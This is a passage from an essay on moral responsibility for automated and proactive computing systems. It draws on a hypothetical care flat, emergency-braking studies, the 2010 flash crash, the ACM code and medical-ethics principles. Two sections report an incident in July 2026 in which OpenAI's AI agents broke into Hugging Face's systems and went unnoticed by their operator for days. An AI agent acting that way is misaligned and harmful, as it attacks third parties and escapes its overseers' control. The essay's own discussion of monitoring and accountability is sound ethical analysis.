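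In the care flat, a person could decide whether to unlock the door, even though speed seems a stronger reason to leave people out here. The door need not open until the ambulance arrives, and there would be few enough alarms for staff to check. With the lower threshold and the same imaginary figures as before, the network unlocks each resident's door unnecessarily about 12 times a year and correctly about twice. In a thousand flats, this comes to roughly 38 alarms a night. If an employee at the monitoring centre spent two minutes on each, speaking to the resident or listening for her, this would take about an hour and a quarter. Alarms might arrive in clusters, though, and the company would have to pay someone to stay awake.

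The moral problem in the care flat comes mostly from the absence of any person, which the care company chose. The network's speed only makes that choice look unavoidable. "Faster than human" is therefore a poor test for which systems existing ethics fails to cover. It includes antilock brakes, which raise few new problems, but not Wiener's bottle factory, which ruins its owner slowly.

### Emergency braking

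Speed is the deciding reason for automatic emergency braking. It also meets the timing condition. Every car with emergency braking in MITRE's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) also had a forward collision warning, so the driver has a chance to brake first, while she still has time.

The 49% reduction in front-to-rear crashes comes from a study in which MITRE combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers with police reports from 16 states. The reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models. The records show whether a car was built with the system, but not whether it was on when the car crashed. If some drivers had turned it off, the reduction with the system on is probably greater than 49%.

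That study counted crashes without measuring their severity, which later work has begun to address. For the 2021–2023 models, a Toyota engineer who co-chairs the partnership told MITRE that rear-end crashes that injure people fell by nearly 60%. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports that a University of Michigan institute and General Motors examined more than 700,000 police-reported crashes and found 57% fewer injury crashes among General Motors vehicles with emergency braking. General Motors takes part in both projects, but the figures are close and the samples are large.

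German data relate more directly to the calculation about the driver. Europa Press' *Los sistemas ADAS reducen hasta un 50% las colisiones por alcance* (2026) reports that cars with the system slow by an average of 40 km/h before a collision, compared with 10 km/h for cars without it. The figures come from German insurers' accident researchers, but they appear in a summary promoting a windscreen repair company, so they deserve some caution. The same article mentions a new American study that found a 49% reduction. That study covers 98 million cars from nine manufacturers, which suggests that it uses MITRE's data again and is not independent support.

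The reduction for people outside a car was much smaller, at 9%. Reaction time is probably not the main obstacle, since a computer that brakes within a fraction of a second for a lorry can presumably do the same for a pedestrian it has recognised. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) reports a test by AAA, the American motoring organisation, that also suggests this. Four new cars with emergency braking for junctions avoided every collision in a standard left-turn test, but three of the four failed to prevent a crash when another vehicle turned into their path. One model did not respond in left-turn runs made without a turn signal, which a driver who knew only that her car had emergency braking would be unlikely to expect.

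The law in the United States is still unsettled. The rule in the Federal Register (2024) requires emergency braking, pedestrian emergency braking and collision warnings on all new light vehicles. It took effect in January 2025, but large manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. Their cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead from speeds of up to 62 miles per hour, or 100 km/h, the speed used in the calculation above. According to Insurance Journal (2025), a carmakers' association called this unrealistic and asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule. The road-safety agency, NHTSA, had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

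In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031, and it is still collecting comments, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the change is final. The agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that the systems had trouble at high speeds and in poor light. Meanwhile, carmakers have voluntarily fitted systems that meet less demanding standards. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported in December that manufacturers had kept a promise to put emergency braking on nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States.

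NHTSA also asked for evidence about cars that brake when nothing is in the way. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes truck drivers' complaints that emergency braking had reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to a guardrail on a bend. The agency has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane.

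A false stop of this kind passes the timing problem to the driver behind. The truck's computer can mistake a shadow for an obstacle in a moment, but she has to notice the brake lights, judge them and stop at human speed. She did not buy the system and may not know the truck has it. Judging by the crash figures, emergency braking probably prevents far more rear-end crashes than it causes, at least in cars. But an engineer who makes it react earlier or to weaker signals has to consider the people behind as well as the person at the wheel.

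### Five seconds in May 2010

In financial markets, by contrast, a very short delay seems to have helped. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash". The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission jointly investigated it. Their staffs published preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

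Much of the trading was in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows an index of large American companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that, by the regulators' timeline, a fund manager's selling algorithm sold about 35,000 of these contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon. Buyers were disappearing from related markets too. In a large fund that follows the same index, waiting buy orders had fallen to a quarter of their level that morning.

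At 2:45:28 a safety mechanism at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised, according to the official report quoted in Drum (2010). The contract began to recover, and the related fund followed. The selling algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause brought buyers back by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange's view of its own mechanism can fairly be doubted, but the regulators' slides from May, published by the SEC (2010), also date the start of the rebound to the pause. The timing is striking, though the evidence rests on timing alone because nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause.

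The five-second pause was half as long as the supervisor of the 200 devices needed for a single check. Nobody diagnosed the market collapse in that time, and the regulators took almost five months to publish their full account. As Wiener had expected, understanding came long after the event. The pause could still help because it did not depend on anyone understanding the collapse. It briefly stopped the exchange of orders, and buyers, some of which may have been programs, needed only to detect that the price had stopped falling.

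A pause delays the harm so that people have time to react. How long it should last depends on what they are supposed to do in the meantime. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee thought that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a longer halt, which the Securities and Exchange Commission approved that June. Exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. That is long enough to telephone a colleague, and perhaps to find out whether the news is true.

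People can also undo some of the harm in markets, whereas they cannot undo a collision. Some shares in the crash sold for as little as a penny because of "stub quotes", token prices at which nobody expects to trade. CME Group wanted exchanges to abolish these and to agree in advance on standards for cancelling clearly erroneous trades. If an exchange can cancel a trade that evening, the harm is not yet irreversible, even if a computer made the trade in a thousandth of a second.

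The selling algorithm's role in the crash is harder to blame on speed. The algorithm ran for about 19 minutes, which would be ample time for a person to notice a falling market and switch it off. Individual trades were far too quick for anyone to inspect, so descriptions of the crash as faster than people could react, which was also Drum's impression, fit the trades better than the algorithm's whole run.

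### A week before anybody knew

Noticing the problem can be by far the longest part of the delay. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's account, reported by Fortune (2026), the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July. The next day, it concluded that the activity was probably connected to the breach, informed Hugging Face and began to contain the problem.

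OpenAI's first suspicion therefore came ten days after the attack began and six days after it ended. The attack lasted four days, which was plenty of time for a person to intervene if anyone at the company had known about it. This is close to Wiener's picture of ataxia. OpenAI could presumably have shut down its own agents at any point during the attack, but it didn't know that it needed to. It isn't obvious that a slower agent would have changed this, but an earlier alarm might have.

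### Whether speed is ever wrong in itself

So far speed has mattered only because it removes the chance to correct a mistake. Ordinary safety devices suggest that a decision isn't wrong simply because a machine made it before a person could react. An airbag inflates before a driver knows that she has crashed, and nobody would want it to wait for her to decide.

The harder cases are decisions in which taking time seems to be part of treating a person properly. Suppose a tenant appeals against a rent increase and the housing office's program rejects her appeal a twentieth of a second later. Even if the rejection is correct, she may feel that nobody has listened to her. Now suppose that, after many complaints, the office has the program decide just as quickly but holds the letter back for three weeks. She would probably feel better, although the office would have treated her the same way. She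 wanted somebody to consider her reasons and perhaps answer them. The quick reply was evidence that nobody had, and delaying the letter only hides that evidence from her.

Some kinds of consideration inherently take time. A tenant who hears an objection may need a day to think of her answer, and a procedure that ends in a twentieth of a second gives her no chance to give it. The problem is again the mismatch between her speed and the program's. If the program gave its objections at once and then waited as long as she needed, its speed would do her no harm.

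Wiener thought such problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. His example of a process slower than a person was science, in which fifty years are like a day in an individual's life. A scientist sees only a small part of the process and can never fully check whether it serves the ends he cares about. Wiener did not think this excused rushing ahead, and he called it naive to assume that the faster people use their new powers, the better.

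Something similar could easily happen in the care flat. Suppose the medicine schedule leaves the resident slightly too drowsy every day for a year. She walks a little less each month and grows weaker, but her visitors see no change from one week to the next. The dispenser works no faster than a nurse, and somebody could correct the dose on any of hundreds of days. A ban on machines that act faster than people would remove the airbag but would not affect this dispenser.

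## Whether designers and owners can take the user's place

A nurse chose the dose that made the resident drowsy. She entered it once, and the dispenser repeated it for a year. Much of what happens in the care flat also follows from earlier human decisions, which suggests a simple objection to Venter and colleagues. If people still make the decisions, only earlier, then computer ethics needs to address different people, but its rules hardly need to change. "Do not use a computer to harm people" becomes "Do not build, buy or set up a network that harms people".

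Deciding in advance may leave people with fewer excuses, a point the ethicist Patrick Lin made in a talk included in the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*. A driver who swerves to avoid a pedestrian reacts in an instant, but someone who programs a car to swerve has premeditated it, and Lin noted that law and ethics treat premeditated decisions differently.

### Samuel's answer to Wiener

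Arthur Samuel made a version of this objection in September 1960, four months after Wiener had warned that people may understand a machine too late to correct it. Samuel denied that a machine has a will, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer wrote.

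Samuel's own checkers program, which learned to beat him, is the obvious test. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that he gave the program the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of factors that people thought had something to do with the game. He did not know how much weight each factor should have, or even whether it should count for or against a position. So Samuel supplied the aim of winning, but he supplied the good moves only in the weak sense that a teacher who sets an exercise supplies the pupil's answer.

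Burck (1964) reports in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel attributed his defeats to the machine's memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel meant to show that the machine's success was not mysterious. But he also conceded most of Wiener's point about time, since someone who needs years to check a move cannot correct it before the machine plays it. Samuel never shared Wiener's alarm, and still thought that people who did were "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981).

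Samuel seems right about purposes, and his view usefully directs attention to people. But sharing a purpose is rarely enough for blame. A woman who hires a courier shares his purpose of delivering her parcel, but she is not at fault if he runs a red light, unless she told him to hurry or knew that he drove badly. We can blame the courier instead. If a machine had carried the parcel, we could consider only the people behind it, and whether any of them deserved blame would depend on what they could have known and changed.

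### What professional ethics asks of the engineer

Ethical rules for designers already exist. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) replaced its 1992 code in 2018, and Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* introduced the new one with examples such as thermostats and sensor networks, which suit the care flat. ACM (2018) wrote the code for computing professionals, including students, and for "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", but only ACM members must commit to it. ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics rules on complaints.

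The ACM code is most helpful with the bathroom radar. The commandment against snooping was hard to apply to a recording that nobody opens, but the code requires the company to get the resident's informed consent before collecting the data. The company must also collect no more than it needs, decide when to delete the data, and let her see it and correct mistakes.

The code requires professionals to disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to the people concerned, so the company should tell the resident that the lower threshold will unlock her door for no reason about 12 times a year. Professionals must also minimise harm. Asking her before unlocking the door takes almost no effort, so it is difficult to see how an engineer who followed the code could defend the current practice of unlocking it without asking first. But the code, like the commandments, doesn't determine which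 threshold to use, and ACM says explicitly that it is not "an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

It also covers decisions that the commandments leave out. If the company plans to stop supporting the hall computer, for example, it must warn people long beforehand and help them move to something else.

The ACM code covers some important decisions in the flat barely or not at all. The nurse answers to nursing ethics for the medicine schedule. A relative who buys a gadget for the flat uses computing in an impactful way, but she has probably never heard of the ACM. The most awkward case is the manager who decided not to pay anyone to check alarms at night. That decision affects the resident more than most of the software does, and the manager may know nothing about computing.

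The 1992 code was still in force when Venter and colleagues wrote their abstract, so the 2018 code doesn't prove them wrong about 2005. But it does show that computing professionals could write much of the missing guidance themselves. Other professions are doing something similar. ICE (2026), the British institution for civil engineers, overhauled its code of conduct in April, partly in response to AI.

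Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the group that wrote the 2018 code, once took a much narrower view. Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, quote his 1991 claim that computer ethics makes sense only if it keeps to actions within the individual professional's "horizon of control". They found this too restrictive, because privacy and reliability concern everybody. They also warned that if the profession's defenders reply by treating every citizen as a sort of computing professional, their position becomes impossible to refute but empty. The 2018 code's phrase about anyone who uses computing in an impactful way could become empty in the same way. Gotterbarn's horizon is still useful, because it is hard to blame a designer for something beyond her control, and much of what happens in a network may be beyond it.

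### Many hands

Suppose a burglar walks into the flat on the night the wristband fell off the bedside table. The wristband's manufacturer made it sensitive because earlier customers had complained about missed falls. The radar's manufacturer never claimed the radar could detect anyone in the bedroom. A programmer followed her instructions for combining the two readings, the care company picked a threshold from the range she offered, and the engineer typed it in. Each of them could blame someone else and be partly right.

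The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands", according to NEBHE, a higher-education body in New England. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described it as one of four barriers to holding anyone accountable for what computers do. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, list the other three: developers dismiss bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum's 1996 examples included the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine involved in deaths and injuries at six sites.

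The ACM code partly supports the excuse about bugs. Under the code, professionals should know about "the inevitability of software errors" and how unlikely they are to anticipate every operating condition. But the code presents this knowledge as preparation for taking on responsibility. An engineer who expects errors can arrange for someone to find them, so she has less excuse than a colleague who sincerely believed her program was perfect.

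The problem of many hands is old and can arise without speed or learning. Organisations often deal with it by making one person answer for the whole. The care company could appoint a manager who must approve all the settings in a flat together and can refuse. She would not have caused the burglary any more than the others did, but she would have accepted the job of explaining it and putting it right.

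A person whom a company makes responsible for its network would need real authority and enough time to use it, or she would only be a scapegoat chosen in advance. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes operators of the Patriot missile system who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they lacked training. The operators were the last people who could have intervened, but the designers of the displays and whoever planned the training had much more time to prevent a mistake.

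### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

Appointing a manager helps less if the machine can change its behaviour after she has approved it. The programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias built an argument on this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He wrote that a person is responsible for an action only if she has suitable control over it. She must know the particular facts surrounding the action, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives.

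Matthias thought that the operating manual for an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. For something as familiar as a candle, the manual is implicit. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

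A machine that learns after it is sold no longer behaves as its manual describes. Matthias imagined an office tower with lifts that adapt to the traffic by trial and error. One of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer might prove that average waiting times will eventually fall to a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings. It could not have prevented all such errors either, since the lift learns by making them. Nobody could supervise 16 lifts in a 90-floor building in real time. Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and he called this the responsibility gap.

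The care flat as described so far has no such gap, because the threshold stays where the company set it. Suppose instead that the network adjusts the threshold itself, using scores that ambulance crews give after each visit. The crews dislike waiting outside, so they give higher scores when they find the door open. Over a year the threshold gradually falls until the door unlocks whenever the resident drops a book, a setting that nobody chose or predicted.

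Even so, somebody at the company should have predicted that ambulance crews' scores would favour the crews themselves. Matthias's argument seems weakest where it needs the control condition to require knowledge of the particular error. In a footnote he sets statistics aside because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee against errors. But people often hold one another responsible for risks known only statistically. A drunk driver cannot know whether she will hit anyone, or whom, and she would almost never be to blame for an accident if blame required her to foresee that particular one.

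ACM's booklet includes an invented case that also counts against Matthias's view. A company sells schools a web filter that learns from its users' feedback. Activist groups appear to have exploited the feedback system, and the filter begins to block pages on vaccination and on gay and lesbian marriage. Although nobody at the company wanted this, ACM's analysis finds that the company should have protected the filter better against deliberate misuse, and that its developers must correct the fault.

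### Three correct devices and a cold bedroom

Harm can also come from machines that neither learn nor malfunction. In *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, Reinhart distinguishes the problem of many hands from cases in which an unexpected combination of factors causes harm. The following example, including the flat, is invented.

The resident's daughter buys an air monitor for the bedroom. It signals the window to open when the air is stale and to close when the air is fresh again. The care company fitted the window's motor, which will not close the window while a sensor detects a person within reach, because it might crush their fingers. The landlord installed the heating, which turns the radiator off while the window is open to avoid wasting heat. Three manufacturers made these devices, and all three rules are sensible.

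At one o'clock on a freezing night, the resident is asleep in her bed beside the window, and the monitor opens it. The air is fresh within ten minutes, but the motor detects her and refuses to close the window, so the radiator stays off. Suppose that the room started at 20 °C, that it is 0 °C outside, and that each hour the room loses a tenth of the remaining difference. After *n* hours its temperature in degrees is:

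temperature = 20 × 0.9ⁿ

At seven o'clock, after six hours, it is 10.6 °C, which is dangerously cold for a frail woman under a light blanket.

If any one of the devices had been absent or simpler, she would probably have been fine. Without the monitor, the window would have stayed shut. An ordinary motor would have closed it after ten minutes, and an ordinary radiator would have kept heating the room, at some expense. So each manufacturer could test its own product thoroughly, even alongside one of the others, without finding the problem. If shops sold 20 models of each device, there would be 8,000 combinations of three. Testing one a day would take almost 22 years, and the tester would also have to think of putting the bed beside the window.

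Every machine in this story was predictable, and the manufacturers could have printed all three rules on the boxes. But the daughter, the care company and the landlord each knew about only one device, and they had no common employer who could appoint someone to check all the devices in the room together.

In the same talk, Lin described a similar case in which two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a textbook into the millions of dollars. If one seller always charges 1.3 times its rival's price, and the rival always charges 0.99 times the first seller's, each round multiplies the price by 1.287, and a $50 book passes a million dollars in the fortieth round. Charging slightly less than a competitor is an ordinary commercial decision, and so is charging more because customers trust you. Lin said more generally that the behaviour of complex systems becomes even harder to predict when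 two of them interact for the first time.

### Blame for the decision to deploy

Some people think there is no responsibility gap. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* also uses the example of lifts, but older ones. About a hundred years ago, lifts had human operators, and when automatic lifts arrived, nobody complained of a gap. Liability for accidents passed to the manufacturer if the design was faulty, to the building's owner if maintenance was poor, or to a passenger who misused the lift. This is a good precedent for the fixed threshold in the care flat. It is less helpful for Matthias's lift, where the design was sound, the maintenance was adequate and the passenger was only waiting.

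Releasing an unpredictable machine is itself a decision, and the person who makes it can know that the machine is unpredictable. She may then be to blame for the release even if she could not have foreseen what followed. The ACM code supports this view. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals must reassess the risks frequently while the system is in use, "or it should not be deployed". The code also refers people who work on pervasive systems to a further principle which, according to Communications of the ACM, calls for deeper analysis of emergent systems such as machine learning.

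Matthias anticipated some of this when he allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. But he doubted that there was always a safer system to sell, and he thought society could not do without machines that learn. That depends on the machine. Planetary exploration may well need machines that learn. In the care flat, a fixed threshold already catches either 15 or 19 of every 20 falls, so a company would need a good reason to replace it with one that learns.

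The reply still doesn't cover every case. Suppose a manufacturer sells an emergency braking system that prevents many more crashes than it causes, warns drivers about its faults and investigates every complaint. A car with the system brakes for an unusual shadow, and the driver behind is hurt. If the manufacturer was right to sell the system, it can hardly be to blame for selling it, and nobody could have foreseen that shadow. The responsibility gap here is the kind found in any accident. Matthias gives an ordinary example in which a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and society shares the cost.

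People should object when somebody creates a gap in responsibility for his own convenience, such as by avoiding finding out what his machine is doing. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why ignorance needs examining. Matthias held that a machine's creator loses control when he learns of a fault too late to intervene. OpenAI first suspected its own agents ten days after the attack began. But even if nobody there wanted the agents to attack another company, OpenAI decided to run them and could decide how closely to watch them. Its late discovery therefore cannot count as an excuse until somebody has established what monitoring was possible and why it did not raise the alarm earlier.

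Matthias also seems to have moved in this direction. The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". His 2004 argument was about people who could not fairly bear responsibility, while this complaint is about people who escape responsibility they ought to bear.

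### Paying without being at fault

A legal system can also decide who pays without deciding who is to blame. Under liability without fault, a person who keeps a tiger pays for the injuries it causes even if she built the cage carefully. The law could likewise make the care company pay for every burglary that follows a needless unlocking. The victims would not have to prove that anybody had been careless, and the company would have a reason to reduce needless unlockings.

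Liability might reduce mistakes in the wrong way, though. In a thousand flats, the lower threshold needlessly unlocks 12,000 doors a year and the higher one 1,000. Suppose that one needless unlocking in 3,000 leads to a burglary and that each burglary costs £3,000. A company that pays for burglaries but not for missed falls would then pay £12,000 a year with the lower threshold and £1,000 with the higher one. It could save £11,000 a year by choosing the higher threshold, which misses about 400 more falls. A liability rule therefore has to cover both kinds of mistake, and somebody has to put a price on a missed fall.

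Money also settles only part of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and it credits Nissenbaum and others with drawing attention to answerability. A resident who has received £3,000 may still want someone to explain why her door was open and change the setting. Matthias mostly discussed legal and moral responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Insurance, which he mentioned in a footnote, can close the legal gap even if the moral one remains.

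In the cold bedroom, it is unclear who should pay. A law about defective products would not help, because none of the three products is defective. A legislature could make the landlord or the care company pay, or divide the cost among the manufacturers. Any of these rules would compensate the resident, but the payer could reduce the danger only if it could find out what else was in the room.

### Machines that act for somebody

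Deborah Johnson, who had predicted that ordinary ethics would absorb computer ethics, offered another way to keep people in view. She and Thomas Powers presented *Computers as surrogate agents* at ETHICOMP in 2004, a year before the meeting that lists the abstract by Venter and colleagues. A surrogate acts on another person's behalf, as a lawyer does for a client. On Johnson's view, a computer system can do something similar, although it has no interests of its own and cannot take the blame. (Other philosophers would count some machines as moral agents.)

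The designer can therefore usefully ask whose surrogate the lock is. If it acts for the resident, it should let an ambulance crew in when she needs one and otherwise keep her door shut, as she would herself. If it acts for the care company, it may open early to spare the company a complaint from the crew. A lawyer who secretly served the other side would be disloyal even if he made no mistakes. A lock that has learned to open early to avoid crews' complaints has a comparable fault, and the people who chose its scores are responsible for it.

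The comparison is less useful when several surrogates interact. The air monitor served the daughter's wish for fresh air, the motor protected the resident's fingers, and the heating saved the landlord's money, so each did what a loyal surrogate should. In *Ethical issues in Web services*, Pretorius and Barnard planned to use Johnson and Powers's idea, among others, to examine online services one technical layer at a time. They left the ethical connections between neighbouring layers for future work, but connections of that kind caused the trouble in the bedroom.

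Addressing ethics to designers and owners instead of users therefore works better than Venter and colleagues allowed, but not in every case. When many people contribute to a system, responsibility can still be assigned if they work within a single organisation that gives somebody the authority to answer for the whole. Unforeseen learning by the system excuses people much less often than Matthias thought, and the remaining cases look like ordinary accidents, which insurance can cover. The bedroom case is harder because the resident would still wake up cold even if the daughter, the care company and the landlord each followed the ACM code conscientiously.

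The code partly addresses this. When a system becomes part of society's infrastructure and no appropriate standards of care exist, professionals must ensure that somebody develops them. A standard for bedrooms would have to cover products from companies unaware of each other, and someone would have to visit the flat to check which products were there. A pharmacist does a similar check for a patient whose drugs are prescribed by several doctors.

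## Borrowing the principles and institutions of medical ethics

Venter and colleagues wanted proactive computing to borrow medicine's widely taught principles about how to treat patients. By the end of their abstract, they doubted that the principles would work without institutions like those in medicine, which has many. For example, a pharmacist can compare one doctor's prescription with another's because she has training, access to records and the authority to refuse a dangerous combination.

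### The four clinical principles

The principles come from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, two American ethicists who published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. McCormick's *Principles of Bioethics* summarises them for students and illustrates them with cases.

Respect for autonomy means letting patients decide about their own treatment. A decision counts as the patient's own if she makes it intentionally, understands it and is free of controlling influences, which is why doctors need her informed consent. McCormick's example is a Jehovah's Witness, who may refuse a blood transfusion once the doctor has explained that refusing could be fatal. Beneficence is the duty to benefit patients, including by acting to prevent or remove harm. Non-maleficence is the duty not to harm them, whether by acting or by failing to act. Justice concerns fair shares of scarce resources, such as donor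 organs. Beauchamp and Childress listed six possible measures of a fair share, including need, merit and what people can buy, which would produce very different waiting lists.

The Ethics Centre's *Big Thinkers Thomas Beauchamp James Childress* explains that by "do no harm" the two ethicists meant no unnecessary or unjustified harm. Taken literally, the principle would rule out surgery. A doctor should therefore consider whether the harm is proportionate to the likely good, and whether another treatment would achieve the same result with less harm.

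None of the principles automatically outranks the others. McCormick describes each as a prima facie duty, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for a duty that binds unless a stronger one conflicts with it. For example, removing an infected appendix exposes the patient to a small risk from surgery and anaesthetic, but leaving it in is far more dangerous, so the doctor operates.

McCormick also reports an objection by Bernard Gert and colleagues, who think most of the principles are too vague to guide action and there is no agreed method for resolving conflicts between them. The care flat supports this objection. Beneficence favours the lower threshold because it catches more falls, and non-maleficence favours the higher one because the door would open needlessly on fewer nights. Somebody who accepts all four principles still has to choose a threshold. But the principles do oblige her to find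 out what the resident wants and to look for a less harmful way to get the same benefit, such as having the loudspeaker ask first.

### From the clinic to the network

Venter and colleagues start from the purpose of proactive computing, which people often promote as a way to improve wellbeing. Medicine has the same aim. If the purpose of an activity determines its ethics, two activities with the same purpose should share principles.

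The proponents of this reasoning call it insufficient. They mention a difficulty that comes from Aristotle, who explained what makes a thing good by its purpose. A knife is for cutting, so sharpness is one of its virtues. By the same reasoning, a network whose purpose is human wellbeing would have virtues too. This is not a problem if "virtue" means only something like reliability. But Aristotle's moral virtues, such as courage and justice, are settled habits of choosing well, and few people would agree that a device such as a door lock makes choices.

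A shared purpose is also weak evidence that medical ethics suits proactive networks. Restaurants aim at their customers' wellbeing and can poison them, but waiters do not ask for informed consent before serving food. Many proactive networks also have some other purpose. The heating in the cold bedroom, for example, turned itself off to save the landlord money.

Venter and colleagues therefore add two parallels. Medicine and proactive computing can each do harm as well as good, and in both the individual is vulnerable while expecting to benefit. The restaurant also fits the first parallel, so the comparison with medicine depends mostly on the second. Unlike a diner, who can taste the soup and leave, a patient under anaesthetic or a sleeping resident cannot leave, and both depend on technical judgements that they could hardly check even if they were awake.

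Medicine protects vulnerable people partly by requiring competence. *Medical ethics*, an article in the BMJ, says doctors must be able to provide the benefits they profess to provide, which requires rigorous training. A network can put people without such training in a similar caring role. Loke (2019), in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, reports a concern that confidence in non-professional carers equipped with health devices may be misplaced. For example, a daughter who can check her mother's flat on her phone might visit less often, and the sensors would not detect that her mother had stopped eating properly.

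The parallel with medicine is weaker for people who never asked for help. If a truck's computer brakes for a shadow, the driver behind could be hurt, but she is not a patient and has not consented to anything. The clinical principles fit best where one identifiable person receives most of the benefit and bears most of the risk, as the resident of the care flat roughly does.

### Taking the principles away one at a time

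Venter and colleagues argue that each principle is necessary, meaning that abuses may follow without it. In the care flat, for example, suppose the care company follows three of the principles and drops the fourth. If it can then do something wrong that the other three allow, the fourth is necessary.

Without respect for autonomy, the company could put a camera in a resident's bathroom. Suppose the camera catches every fall and never unlocks the door needlessly, the recordings are secure, and every resident gets one. The resident is safer, but she hates it. Loke mentions this worry about continual observation, even when it is for people's own good. One could argue that a camera she hates does not benefit her. *Medical ethics* similarly says that a mastectomy may be a net benefit for one woman with breast cancer, while for another the loss outweighs even the prospect of a longer life. This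 argument takes the resident's values into account, but the company still decides whether the camera benefits her. Respect for autonomy lets her refuse it even if the company has judged correctly.

Without beneficence, the network could detect that a customer is lying on the floor and do nothing, because she has paid for heating control and not for the emergency service. The company explained this clearly, offers everyone the same terms and did not cause her fall. It might still violate non-maleficence, if doing nothing counts as harm. According to the Ethics Centre, some people think that the four principles are really three, and cases like this make it hard to separate avoiding harm from doing good. Beneficence is necessary here only if non-maleficence is defined fairly narrowly.

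Without the principle of non-maleficence, the company could use the good it does to justify the harm it causes. On the earlier figures, the lower threshold lets the company detect about 1,900 of the 2,000 falls in a thousand flats each year, but it also leads to about four burglaries. The company knows that asking first would prevent some of these burglaries, but it does not ask, because it already does far more good than harm. McCormick describes a common view that beneficence is a limited duty, since a doctor may choose whom to accept as a patient, while the duty not to harm is constant. On that view, the company cannot use the falls it detects to excuse burglaries it could easily have prevented.

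Without the principle of justice, the network could work well for most residents and badly for a few. Suppose it detects 19 of 20 falls for people who walk but only 10 of 20 for people who use wheelchairs, because the company tested it only on people who walk. Every resident knows the figures and has agreed to them, and even the wheelchair users are safer than they would be without it. The company could fix the problem cheaply but prefers to improve its app for relatives. The wheelchair users' grounds for complaint come mainly from justice.

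The claim that each principle is necessary is therefore fairly well supported, though it is most doubtful for beneficence. But "necessary" can mean that people must always consider a principle or that they must always satisfy it. Doctors need only consider each one, as the appendix operation shows. Venter and colleagues say that a network too fast to consult anybody seems "inherently unethical", which follows only if people must always satisfy each principle.

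### Bad intent and the word "user"

The definitions in the abstract are at most a sentence long, and the one for non-maleficence has an important flaw, because it requires only that nobody use the computer "with bad intent". Nobody in the care flat has bad intent, so none of the needless unlockings, the year of drowsiness or the cold bedroom violates it. The care company could stop testing its sensors out of laziness and still comply.

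The definition would suit "non-malevolence", because malevolence is wishing harm and maleficence is doing it. McCormick explains that in medicine, exposing someone to a careless or unreasonable risk counts as negligence, and doctors have to meet a proper standard of care. *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* discusses how much risk is permissible in research on children, where the researchers presumably wish the children no harm.

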